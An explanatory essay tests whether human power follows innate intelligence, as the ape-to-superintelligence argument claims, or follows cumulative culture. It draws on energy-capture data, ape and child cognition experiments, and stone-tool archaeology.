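# Cultural evolution and the growth of human technological power: does power follow innate intelligence?

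## The claim that greater intelligence brings greater power

Humans have more influence over the earth than any other animal, and a common explanation is that humans are more intelligent. Since the 1960s, some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied this explanation to machines, arguing that if intelligence put humans in charge of the other animals, a machine more intelligent than humans could end up in charge of humans. A rival explanation, from anthropology and economic history, is that human power comes mostly from culture, meaning the skills, tools and beliefs that people learn from one another. Its supporters point out that human power grew mostly in the last few thousand years, when they think innate intelligence rose little or not at all.

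If intelligence by itself brings power, a machine might gain power soon after it becomes more intelligent than people. If power comes mostly from a slowly built stock of knowledge, tools and cooperation, the machine's access to that stock, and the time it takes to add to it, may matter more than its raw ability.

### From apes to machines

The argument from the human-chimpanzee comparison runs as follows:

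1. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees.
2. Humans are more powerful than chimpanzees because they are more intelligent.
3. What holds between chimpanzees and humans also holds between humans and a more intelligent machine.
4. So a machine more intelligent than humans would be more powerful than humans.

Hardly anyone disputes that humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees. The argument also assumes that this difference in intelligence caused the difference in power, and that what holds for these two species would hold for machines.

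The mathematician Irving John Good (1964) made an early version of the claim, without comparing humans to apes, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

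Good wrote little about how intelligence would lead to power. He came closest when he estimated the value of the ultraintelligent machine. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the world and suggested a million times that sum for the machine, though he noted that its value might be negative. He also cited an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human, and remarked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. If so, their intelligence has brought them little power.

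In the summary on the Oxford Martin School's page for *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributes the dominant position of humans to their cleverer brains, since other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and he argues that the fate of humans would likewise come to depend on a superintelligence, a system much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In the book's preface, he describes the human advantage in general intelligence as modest, and writes that it led to language, technology and complex social organisation and then compounded as each generation built on the one before. His explanation therefore includes culture but starts with intelligence.

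The website Intelligence Explosion combines the two lines of thought. It claims that once an AI has improved itself far enough, people would be like chimpanzees watching humans invent fire, farming, writing, science, guns and planes. This vivid comparison compresses hundreds of thousands of years into one scene.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known recent version of this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose first chapter is titled "Humanity's Special Power". In the book's online supplement, on a page titled *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, they write that something about human brains lets people build particle accelerators, develop drugs, invent agriculture and run military campaigns, while mice and chimpanzees can do none of these things. They call that something "intelligence"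 and say that nobody yet understands it well.

Soares added a claim about thresholds on the podcast Clearer Thinking, in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Chimpanzee and human brains are very similar, he said, yet only humans have walked on the moon. Soares infers that a small change in a brain can enormously change what its owner can do, and that nobody knows where the next such change lies. He thinks something came together in human minds and civilisation followed quickly by the standards of evolution, though not overnight. He considers Good's loop of self-improvement plausible but "not central at all" to his case.

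### Intelligence, power and culture

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligence". In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to describe intelligence by what it does, which is to predict the world and steer it. That definition is reasonable for their purposes, but steering the world towards a goal is already very close to having power. On this definition, a person with a library, a laboratory and a thousand colleagues counts as more intelligent than the same person alone on a beach, and the link between intelligence and power becomes nearly true by definition.

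Asking whether intelligence causes power requires a narrower term, *innate intelligence*, which is the part of an individual's problem-solving ability that comes from genes rather than from learning or schooling. *Power* is the ability to change the world to suit one's goals, including when others resist. This definition combines two senses that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*: power-to, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, and power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. A farming village gains power-to when it drains a marsh, while humans have power over Bostrom's gorillas. Bales also warns that one party's gain in power need not disempower another. For example, a basketball coach has power over the players, and they may be better off for it.

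*Social learning* is learning by watching, copying or being taught by others, and many animals do some of it. *Cultural evolution* is change over time in what people learn this way. It produces *cumulative culture* when each generation adds to what it inherits, until no individual could have invented the result alone. For example, most people can learn arithmetic, but few would have come up with Arabic numerals by themselves.

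### Chapman's objection

David Chapman, author of the web-book *Better without AI*, attacks the ape comparison in a section titled "Fear AI Power". He complains that writers on AI risk take it for granted that superintelligence will produce superpowers, and rarely examine which powers or how. His objection contains three separate claims:

1. For hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees.
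2. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution and not because innate intelligence rose.
3. The large increases in power since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from increases in innate intelligence.

A reader can accept any of these claims without the others. If early humans had modern brains and no more power than chimpanzees, innate intelligence was not enough to produce greater power. If power later rose while innate intelligence did not change, something else drove the rise. Chapman is surer about industry ("almost certainly") than about the earlier period ("apparently"), and he calls the role of intelligence in science and technology mainly unknown.

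Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, makes a milder version of the point, giving biology a considerably larger role than Chapman seems to. He calls the human leap a product of cultural evolution "just as much as biological evolution". He presumes that early humans had roughly the same potential as living people to learn science and mathematics, but no surrounding culture that could teach them.

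Another weakness is that humans and chimpanzees are only one pair of species, as the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than the lions and leopards they live alongside, but they do not dominate these predators and are fairly often killed by them. The writer, who disclaims expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls it, and suspects that humans differ in kind from all other animals. Several readers replied that humans differ because they accumulate knowledge across generations.

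One of those replies sets out the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account, in which culture and genes drove each other's evolution. People learned to process their food, which allowed smaller stomachs and bigger brains. Bigger brains could hold more culture, which made bigger brains more useful. If he is right, innate intelligence is partly a product of culture, which complicates the case for both sides because the credit for human power can't be neatly divided between the two.

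### Population and energy since the last ice age

Comparing power across thousands of years requires a measure that applies to every period. In *Social Development*, the historian Ian Morris (2010) uses energy capture, which is all the energy a society obtains per person per day as food, fuel and raw materials. Counting only food would miss most of the change, because a person needs at least about 2,000 kilocalories (kcal) a day and cannot stay healthy on much more than 3,000. The growth is in everything else, including animal feed, firewood, building materials, coal and oil.

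| Date | World population, rounded | Energy capture, kcal per person per day | Region the energy figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE (about 12,000 years ago) | 1 to 10 million | 5,000 | Eastern end of the Mediterranean |
| 1 CE | 200 to 400 million | 31,000 | Roman Mediterranean |
| 1800 | About 1 billion | 38,000 | North-west Europe |
| 2000 | About 6 billion (over 8 billion now) | 230,000 | United States |

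The two columns of figures describe different populations. The population figures are rough estimates for the whole world, and nobody can estimate the earliest to better than a factor of ten. Morris's energy figures cover only the most developed part of what he calls the West, and that part moved from south-west Asia to North America over the period. Slides at the Hoover Institution (2023) label a later version of his series "peak energy capture" for this reason. Multiplying the two columns would therefore greatly overstate humanity's energy use.

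Morris's energy figures also vary in quality. He had good statistics for 2000 and partial ones for 1800. For earlier periods he combined archaeology, texts and comparison with better-documented societies, which he admits "calls for constant guesswork". No plausible error could close the gap between 5,000 and 230,000, but the gap between Rome and 1800 would almost disappear if the Roman figure were ten per cent higher and the later one ten per cent lower. The choice of measure also matters. The economic historian Gregory Clark concluded that the average person in 1800 was no better off than one in 100,000 BC. Morris rejects this because, he argues, Clark and others look only at food and miss the slow growth in everything else.

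The growth rate of energy capture is more informative than its level. A steady annual growth rate *r* equals the natural logarithm of the later figure divided by the earlier one, all divided by the number of years. From 10,000 BCE to 1 CE this gives about 0.02 per cent a year, a doubling every 3,800 years. From 1800 to 2000 it gives 0.9 per cent a year, a doubling every 77 years. The rate rose about fiftyfold, so Bostrom's modest advantage did not simply compound at a fixed rate. A roughly constant level of innate intelligence does not explain that rise on its own.

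Chapman's claims about farming and industry fit these figures fairly well. Energy capture doubled between 10,000 BCE and about 4000 BCE, and the sixfold rise after 1800 took about eight generations. His claim that humans were once no more powerful than chimpanzees fits less well, at least for the end of the ice age. Morris estimates that foragers in 14,000 BCE captured 4,000 kcal a day each, well above what their bodies needed. Hunter-gatherers use the surplus for cooking fuel, clothes, weapons and baskets, none of which chimpanzees have. The claim can therefore hold only for a much earlier time, if at all.

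### Inferring the intelligence of the dead

Population and energy can be used to measure power, but innate intelligence is harder to measure because nobody can test people who died 10,000 years ago. Researchers have to infer it from indirect evidence. Skulls show the volume and rough shape of the brain, but among living people brain size is only weakly correlated with test performance. The dates when populations separated also provide evidence. If two populations separated 50,000 years ago and their descendants learn the same things equally well, their common ancestors probably had the ability already, unless it evolved twice. Geneticists can also use DNA from old bones to calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small statistical associations of many genetic variants with a trait such as years of schooling. But those associations come from studies of living people, most of whom went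 to school, and the same variants may have had different effects, or little effect, in a Bronze Age village.

Tools are poor evidence on whether power follows innate intelligence. A better axe may come from a better brain or from a better teacher, so someone who infers innate intelligence from tools is already assuming that power follows intelligence.

### What each view predicts

On the innate view, power follows innate intelligence, while on the cultural view it follows the accumulated stock of culture and the number of people who share it. Soares's remarks suggest a threshold view between the two, in which brains had to reach a certain level before culture could accumulate, and from then on culture could produce most of the growth in power.

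Suppose ability rises and power does not. Human brains grew long before farming, scores on intelligence tests climbed during the twentieth century, and AI systems have recently gained ability very fast. Someone who holds the innate view should expect power to rise soon afterwards in each case. They can allow for a delay, but a delay of 100,000 years needs a cause, and that cause is then doing much of the explaining. (The rise in test scores came too quickly for genes to account for it, so it tests the effect of problem-solving ability in general and not of innate intelligence.)

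Human power may have grown with farming and industrialisation while innate ability stayed the same. The cultural view predicts this, and the threshold view is consistent with it. Defenders of the innate view have to find a rise in ability that has gone unnoticed, which is why it matters so much whether the population of England changed genetically before the industrial revolution.

Power can also fall. Morris's figures drop from 31,000 kcal under Rome to 25,000 by 700 CE, and a sudden decline in innate intelligence around the Mediterranean is an unlikely cause. Smaller, more isolated cases are better tests, such as Tasmania, where people lost technologies after the sea cut them off, and European explorers stranded without local knowledge. If power depends on culture, even clever people should lose it when they lose their teachers or outside contact. If it depends on innate intelligence, clever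 people should reinvent what they need fairly quickly. A stranded party that worked out for itself how to live in the Arctic would be evidence against the cultural view.

The hardest case for the innate view is groups that are equally able but differ greatly in power. A threshold in the distant past cannot explain the difference, because all the groups crossed it. Some peoples began farming thousands of years before others, and an explorer could starve in a place where local families raised children. But it is hard to show that the groups really were equally able, because skulls and DNA can establish little about ability.

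All of these comparisons except the one with AI are within the human lineage. The original argument began by comparing humans with chimpanzees, where the gap in innate intelligence should be widest. Researchers can measure this gap directly by giving apes and small children the same problems before the children have had much time to learn from anyone.

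## Apes and young children given the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave young children, chimpanzees and orangutans a wider range of tests than anyone had previously used to compare primate species. They wanted to decide between two explanations of human thinking.

The general intelligence hypothesis is that a bigger brain improves memory, learning and planning generally, so children should beat apes by a similar margin at everything. The cultural intelligence hypothesis, which the researchers favoured, is that humans evolved special skills for communicating with and learning from others, and that they use these skills to acquire most of their other abilities. If so, at some early age children should be no better than apes at dealing with objects but already much better at dealing with people.

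The participants were 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year. Each was given 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, or using a stick to reach something. The other six were about dealing with other individuals. In the social learning task, the participant watched someone solve a simple but not obvious problem and then tried to solve it.

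| Correct responses, per cent | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Participants could score a third or a half by guessing on some tasks and zero on others, so the differences between species are more informative than the percentages themselves.

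Children and chimpanzees had the same average score on the physical tests but did well on different ones. Given one chance to pull in a reward with a stick, 74 per cent of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23 per cent of the children. The children were better at using the noise a reward made to work out where it was hidden. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may be distinctive in reasoning about unseen causes in general, including other people's intentions. That would be a broader ability than the one they proposed, and closer to what people usually mean by intelligence.

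About two thirds of the children's 38-point lead over the chimpanzees on the social average comes from a single task. The average is the mean of the three scales below it in the table, and one of those scales, social learning, consists of one task with three trials. Without that task, the lead would be about 20 points, which is still large.

### Ages, testers and other species

The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and some were adults. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), citing the journal *Science*, reports that the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. The tie on physical tasks is therefore partly a product of the design. It can't show that humans and chimpanzees are born with equal ability to deal with objects, because a child of two and a half still has most of childhood ahead, and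 genes also affect how the brain matures after birth. The study does show that children who match chimpanzees on physical tasks are already far ahead of them on social ones.

All the testers were human, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that it mattered whether the partner was a human or another ape. The apes were also bolder than the children around new people and objects, and boldness did not predict their social scores. But a chimpanzee that is relaxed with a human can still learn less from the human than from another chimpanzee.

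The tests may be too coarse. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons and found results largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) makes a similar claim about ravens. If monkeys and ravens do about as well as chimpanzees, either a much larger brain adds little to these abilities or the tests don't measure what it adds. The second possibility weakens the conclusion that toddlers and chimpanzees are equally capable with objects.

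### A puzzle box with three stages

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested whether groups could build up knowledge, not just whether individuals could learn from a demonstration. They gave a puzzle box to groups of animals and groups of children. Sliding a door gave access to a poor reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for the animals, and increasingly large and attractive stickers for the children. Each stage depended on the one before, so a group could advance if its members copied whoever had got furthest and then added a step.

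| Group | Time with the box | Reached stage 2 only | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 children aged three and four | 2.5 hours | 4 | 15 |
| 33 chimpanzees | 30 hours | 4 | 1 |
| One group of about 20 capuchin monkeys | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

The researchers also trained one female chimpanzee in each of four more groups to complete all three stages. The other chimpanzees in those groups did not do much better with a trained companion, so the use of human demonstrators can't explain this result.

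Only the children taught each other. The researchers counted 23 cases, all spoken, such as telling another child which button to push. The children also tended to repeat the move they had just seen another child make, which the chimpanzees and capuchins did not. The children gave away 215 of the stickers they had won, while no chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave food to another.

Teaching and imitation both save a learner from rediscovering each step, and children who received more teaching or copied more tended to get further. Of the 15 who reached the last stage, nine had received teaching and eleven had mostly copied what they saw. All 15 had at least one form of social support, whether teaching, imitation or gifts, while seven of the eight children who never got past the first door had none. The researchers tested several other explanations and found little support for them, including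 that chimpanzees failed because dominant animals kept the box to themselves or because the chimpanzees were content with carrot.

The correlations don't show for certain what caused what. In the AFP report *Is sharing the key to advanced society?* (2012), the anthropologist Clark Barrett and a co-author warn that "unmeasured third variables" might have caused both the teaching and the success. Dean and colleagues answer that the teacher and the learner are different children, so the learner's cleverness can't easily explain why someone else gave a lesson. This reply is good but incomplete, because a child who is keen on the box may attract more help.

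The rewards also differed, and the primatologist Victoria Horner asks, in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, whether children working for candy would have been so easy-going. She also thinks the results do not show that chimpanzees lack cumulative culture altogether, because chimpanzees can imitate and there are hints that they teach each other to crack nuts.

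The most damaging evidence came eight years later, when Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning*, gave the same box to 35 children who each worked alone for at most 20 minutes, with nobody to copy. Nine of them reached the third stage, compared with 15 of the 35 children in groups, a difference small enough to be chance. Being in a group mattered more at the first stage, which more than half of the lone children never completed, compared with eight of those in groups. Reindl and colleagues suspect that other children mainly made the box less daunting, rather than passing on solutions.

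Teaching and imitation were therefore helpful but not necessary. If cumulative culture means culture that no individual could have invented alone, the box did not test it in children. Reindl and colleagues point out that some researchers use a looser definition, which includes any improvement through repeated copying and invention, and by that definition the original experiment is still valid.

Their result also supports innate intelligence, although they do not discuss it in those terms. A quarter of the children solved the problem alone in 20 minutes, while 32 of 33 chimpanzees failed to solve it in 30 hours with companions to watch. The comparison is not entirely fair, since an adult had told the children that the box held three kinds of sticker, each better than the last. These children were also older than those in the 2007 study and had probably handled many buttons and dials. Even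 so, it is hard to believe that the two species differ only in how well they learn from others.

Young children are not especially good at accumulating culture either. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, Reindl and Tennie (2018) gave children an open-ended building task and found that they did not build on one another's work. The paper also describes an experiment by McGuigan and colleagues in which children had to make a tool to reach the harder levels of a box. Groups reached levels that lone children did not, but the groups and lone children had different amounts of time.

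### How much of the adult gap is learned

Adult humans far outperform adult apes on most mental tasks, although Vinding mentions exceptions in working memory and some maze games. Part of the gap must be learned. Herrmann and colleagues found that toddlers judge quantities about as well as apes do, and older children later learn written numerals and arithmetic. The same paper cites a study in which young children and great apes preferred similar ways of keeping track of locations, while older children preferred their own culture's way. Herrmann and colleagues also expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills.

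Nobody can test that expectation ethically. Between the ages of two and twenty, people's brains mature while they are also learning from others, so comparing adults can't separate the two effects. Testing toddlers only partly solves the problem, because they have already spent two and a half years among people who point, talk and demonstrate, and some of their lead on the social tasks may be learned as well.

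The apes in the 2007 study had grown up in close contact with humans who fed and cared for them, and they still averaged 10 per cent on the social learning task. Such contact is much less than a human upbringing, but the result suggests that exposure to humans alone does not produce a human level of social learning. It seems reasonable to conclude that much of the gap between adult humans and apes comes from learning, and that the ability to learn in this way is largely innate, though the tests do not measure how much each contributes.

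### Copying what nobody in the group invented

Until recently, many researchers thought that only humans could copy a skill they were unable to invent. On this view, a chimpanzee that seems to copy is usually working out the method for itself after others have drawn its attention to the right place or object. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia.

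Their apparatus worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball into a hole in the drawer, and push the drawer back in to release peanuts. The machine stood in each enclosure for three months with about 75 balls nearby, and no chimpanzee solved it, although chimpanzees in each group once broke off the lid and took the peanuts. The researchers then trained one female in each group and held 39 two-hour sessions in which the others could watch her.

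Fourteen of the other 64 learned the skill, and each had watched at least nine successful attempts. Who had watched whom explained the order in which they learned far better than independent discovery did. Rachel succeeded after watching nine successful attempts, while Renate watched 406 and never succeeded.

The findings call for some caution because thieves stole part of the video from the first three months, and the evidence for hundreds of failed attempts now rests on the researchers' own observations. In an earlier experiment at the same sanctuary, *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* (2023), four chimpanzees failed to learn to make and use sharp stone tools from human demonstrations. Four animals are too few to show what a species can't do, but chimpanzees may be able to copy some skills and not others.

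In the same year, another team reported a comparable result in bumblebees, which learned from trained companions to open a two-step puzzle box that untrained bees did not open. Bees have tiny brains, so if both results hold, the ability to learn more from others than one could discover alone is neither unique to humans nor dependent on great intelligence. The apes tested in 2007 may have scored low on social learning partly because they had only three trials, while the Zambian chimpanzees had 78 hours.

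In response to growing evidence of animal culture, Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, not because it accumulates. Homing pigeons that fly with partners find more efficient routes home over several generations, but the improvement has to stop once they reach the best possible route. Improvements to computers have no foreseeable endpoint, and each one makes others possible. Reindl and colleagues also report suggestions that open-endedness may separate human culture from that of other animals, and they recommend that future experiments use open-ended tasks. None of the puzzle boxes is open-ended, because each has a last stage.

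Flexibility may be part of the explanation. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, studied 167 American children aged three to five. Most of those who first learned an inefficient way to open a box switched when they saw a better one, unlike chimpanzees in earlier work. A group whose members keep the first method that works will not accumulate improvements for long, even if they copy each other well.

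### A single step or an innate cause

Vinding argues that humans have two things chimpanzees lack entirely: symbolic language, with which they can represent and develop knowledge, and technology that each generation improves. He thinks humans can go from having none to having some only once in each case. People can refine the theory of evolution, for example, but they can't again go from having no explanation of life's history to having one. In his view, a machine more intelligent than people would extend what humans already have, so its advantage over them would not be like their advantage over chimpanzees.

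Vinding supports this with the range of human ability in chess. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, a beginner scores about 300 and the highest human rating ever is 2,882. He cites estimates of about 3,600 for a perfect machine. The gap between a beginner and the best human is thus more than three times the gap between the best human and perfect play. He grants that chess is a limited game. This matters because a player can do no better than play perfectly, while science and engineering may leave much more room to improve on the best humans.

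Vinding is right that some steps can happen only once, but later steps can still be large. He describes the growth in energy use since the first technology as merely quantitative, yet energy capture in the richest regions rose sixfold after 1800, which transformed what people could do to the world and to each other. The new animal studies also make it seem less likely that the starting point was zero, at least for social learning. And a step that can't be repeated may still be followed by a step of a different kind.

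A defender of the innate view can accept nearly all of this evidence and still argue that innate ability is the root cause and culture is how it takes effect. Chimpanzees have lived beside humans in sanctuaries and laboratories for decades without acquiring science, so, on this argument, some innate change in the human line must have made culture possible. The experiments are consistent with such a change having been necessary. But the threshold view also treats it as necessary, and still allows culture to have produced most of the later growth in power.

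If the innate change mainly helped individuals to solve problems alone, human history supports the idea that a better problem-solver gains power. But if it mainly helped them to learn from others, the benefit depended on having others worth learning from. The 2007 results favour the second explanation, though the children who opened the three-stage box alone are evidence that the change also helped somewhat with solving problems alone.

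### How genes and culture may have shaped each other

In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, Henrich (2023) proposes that a change in ecological conditions well over a million years ago allowed an ancestral primate with roughly ape-like abilities to begin accumulating culture, without any special mutation to start the process. Once useful skills had built up, individuals gained more by learning well from others, so natural selection favoured better learners. Better learners could preserve and improve more skills, which further increased the advantage of learning well.

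Cumulative culture is hard to start. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so it is an advantage only if there is plenty worth learning, and there isn't much to learn until good learners have let culture accumulate. Biologists call such an obstacle a fitness valley, in which intermediate forms do worse than the forms on either side. This would explain why other apes learn socially to some extent but have no industry.

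In Henrich's account, selection acted on more than the size of stomachs and brains. Water containers and tracking skills made it worthwhile to run long distances after prey, which favoured springy feet. He thinks selection also favoured tendencies to trust what others teach over one's own experience and to learn from successful or respected people. Another mechanism he describes needs no genetic change. He and Michael Muthukrishna use the term *collective brain* for a population of connected people who pool and recombine ideas. A larger and better connected population should produce and keep more technology even if its members are no cleverer.

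Henrich therefore accepts part of both readings, since he thinks the innate abilities are real but partly a product of culture. His account is weakest on the order of events. Herrmann and colleagues think that the crucial social skills had probably not yet evolved in *Homo erectus* one to two million years ago. This fits Henrich's account if culture was already accumulating before those skills appeared. But one of their reasons is that there are few signs of elaborate cultural differences between groups at that time, which counts against the view that cumulative culture was by then driving human evolution. Tests on living children and apes can't settle the order, because the two lineages separated about six million years ago and nobody can test the species in between.

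## Brain growth and stone tools before farming

Skulls and stone tools are most of what survives from the species that lived between the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees and the first farmers. A skull shows the brain's volume and rough shape, and a tool shows something its maker could do. If power follows innate intelligence, and a bigger brain means more innate intelligence, tools should have improved at about the time brains grew. Brain size is only a weak guide to ability, but for most of the last three million years, skulls are the only evidence of ability other than the tools.

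### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured the complexity of stone toolmaking by counting the steps in each known method. These steps, called "procedural units", are distinct operations such as preparing the edge of a stone before striking a flake from it. ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology* reports that they ranked 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites.

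The number of steps needed to make a tool shows little about culture unless we know how many steps a toolmaker could manage without inherited knowledge. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) describes the researchers' three comparisons: the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, stone tools made by people with no experience of the craft, and stone flaked at random. A tool that took many more steps than any of these probably depended on knowledge from earlier generations.

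| Period | Steps in toolmaking | Typical brain volume, rounded | Main species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 | 450 to 650 ml | *Australopithecus*, earliest *Homo* |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | Up to 7 | 800 to 1,100 ml | *Homo erectus* |
| From about 600,000 years ago | Up to 18 | 1,200 to 1,450 ml | *Homo heidelbergensis*, Neanderthals, *Homo sapiens* |

A living chimpanzee's brain is about 400 ml. For the first 1.5 million years, toolmakers used sequences of steps no longer than the comparison groups could manage. Over the next 1.2 million years, the longest sequence grew from four steps to seven, or one extra step every 400,000 years (about 16,000 generations). Then sequences of up to 18 steps appeared. Paige and Perreault conclude that toolmakers relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. That is some 300,000 years before the oldest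 known *Homo sapiens* fossils, and possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and living people separated.

Other evidence points to the same period. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* cites experiments in which people today tried to learn ancient toolmaking methods. The results indicate that many of the later hand-axes and similar tools would be hard or impossible to learn to make alone or just by watching. Toolmakers also began to fix stone points to wooden shafts, which meant preparing each part separately and joining them, often with an adhesive.

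But cumulative culture could well have started earlier than 600,000 years ago. The inexperienced toolmakers in the comparison had modern brains and had spent their lives among manufactured objects, so they could probably manage more than an *Australopithecus* could have invented. Skills in woodworking, tracking or preparing food leave few traces, and techniques can improve without adding steps. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that two older studies, often cited as evidence that human culture accumulates, found that discoveries multiplied and that inventions grew out of earlier inventions. Neither result shows that technology became more complex. Henrich's account, in which culture was already shaping human genes well over a million years ago, therefore remains possible, though stone tools from that time give it little support.

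The jump may be somewhat exaggerated. The figures of seven and 18 are maximums, and a maximum tends to rise as archaeologists examine more sites. With only 62 sequences spread over 3.3 million years, one unusual find could also change the date of the jump considerably.

### Brains that grew faster than tools improved

Brain volume and tool complexity both rose, which gives the innate view some support, but the sizes of the changes do not match well. Between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, the brain roughly doubled and toolmaking gained about three steps. Toolmaking gained eleven steps with the next increase in brain volume, even though that increase was proportionally smaller.

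Stone flaking also began before most of the brain growth. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* uses the dates of known sites to estimate that the Oldowan, the earliest widespread tradition of flaked stone, began between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. Including older-looking tools from Lomekwi in Kenya moves the estimate for the first flaked stone back to about 3.9 million years ago. At that time, the toolmakers' brains were not much bigger than a chimpanzee's.

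Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, checked whether early toolmakers ever lost the skill. They found no gaps between dated Oldowan sites in Africa long enough to suggest a loss, although frequent reinvention would also leave no gaps. If the skill did pass down without a break, then social learning, whether by teaching or copying, can preserve a skill for more than a million years with almost no improvement.

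Part of the growth in brains may have had little to do with intelligence. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* points out that human ancestors' bodies grew at the same time, and a larger body usually comes with a larger brain. Neanderthals are also a problem for explanations based on brain volume. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives a mean of 1,415 ml for 25 adult Neanderthals, at least as large as the average today. They were capable enough to build ring-shaped structures inside Bruniquel Cave in France about 176,000 years ago, yet they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* had spread into Europe. Their brains had different proportions from modern ones, so a defender of the innate view can still argue that the organisation of the brain mattered more than its size.

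### The long wait for farming

The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. The first farmers lived about 12,000 years ago, so the species spent roughly 96 per cent of its history without farming. The archaeologist Colin Renfrew used the term "sapient paradox" for the long delay between the appearance of modern humans and the changes that came with settled life.

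The delay is a serious problem for the innate view. If people had modern minds all along, something other than better minds must have determined when the change happened. Climate is one candidate, since farming began only after the last ice age, and the slow accumulation of knowledge is another.

Perhaps, though, people did not always have modern minds. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* notes that the Jebel Irhoud people had faces like ours but long, low braincases like those of Neanderthals. *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens* describes a rounded braincase as one of the features that most clearly separate living people from older kinds of human. In 2018 Simon Neubauer and colleagues reported that the brain had reached its modern size by the time of the Jebel Irhoud people, but that its shape changed gradually and reached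 the modern range only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

This weakens Chapman's argument, because he can't simply assume that innate ability stayed the same for 300,000 years. Nobody knows what the change in shape did, so it's unclear how much it weakens the argument. *Quantum Leaps* connects the rounder shape and a larger parietal lobe (a region towards the top and back of the brain) with a reorganised cortex and changed mental abilities. A skull can't show which abilities changed, or whether the change made anyone better at solving problems.

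The spread of people around the world puts some limit on how recently an important change in innate ability could have happened. By 35,000 years ago people were living in Africa, Asia, Europe and Australia, and the descendants of all these populations can learn farming, writing and mathematics. Their common ancestors therefore probably had the necessary abilities, unless the genes for them spread between distant populations afterwards. If innate ability was still changing 35,000 years ago, the paradox is much smaller, but it does not disappear, because another 23,000 years, or about 900 generations, passed before anyone farmed.

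### Whether brains shrank after the ice age

Many researchers think that brains became smaller in the last 10,000 years, just as human power began to grow quickly. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation* puts the loss at about 10 per cent, or 100 to 150 ml. *Shrunken Social Brains?* reports that smaller bodies do not fully explain the reduction.

It also explains why this is surprising. Among primates, species that live in larger groups tend to have larger brains. The social brain hypothesis attributes this to the mental demands of keeping track of many companions. *From Pleistocene to Holocene* uses the same hypothesis to put the first large permanent settlements of south-west Asia in evolutionary context. But if living in bigger groups required bigger brains, the people in those settlements should have had them. If their brains were the same size or smaller, they must have managed life in larger groups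 some other way, such as through shared customs and institutions.

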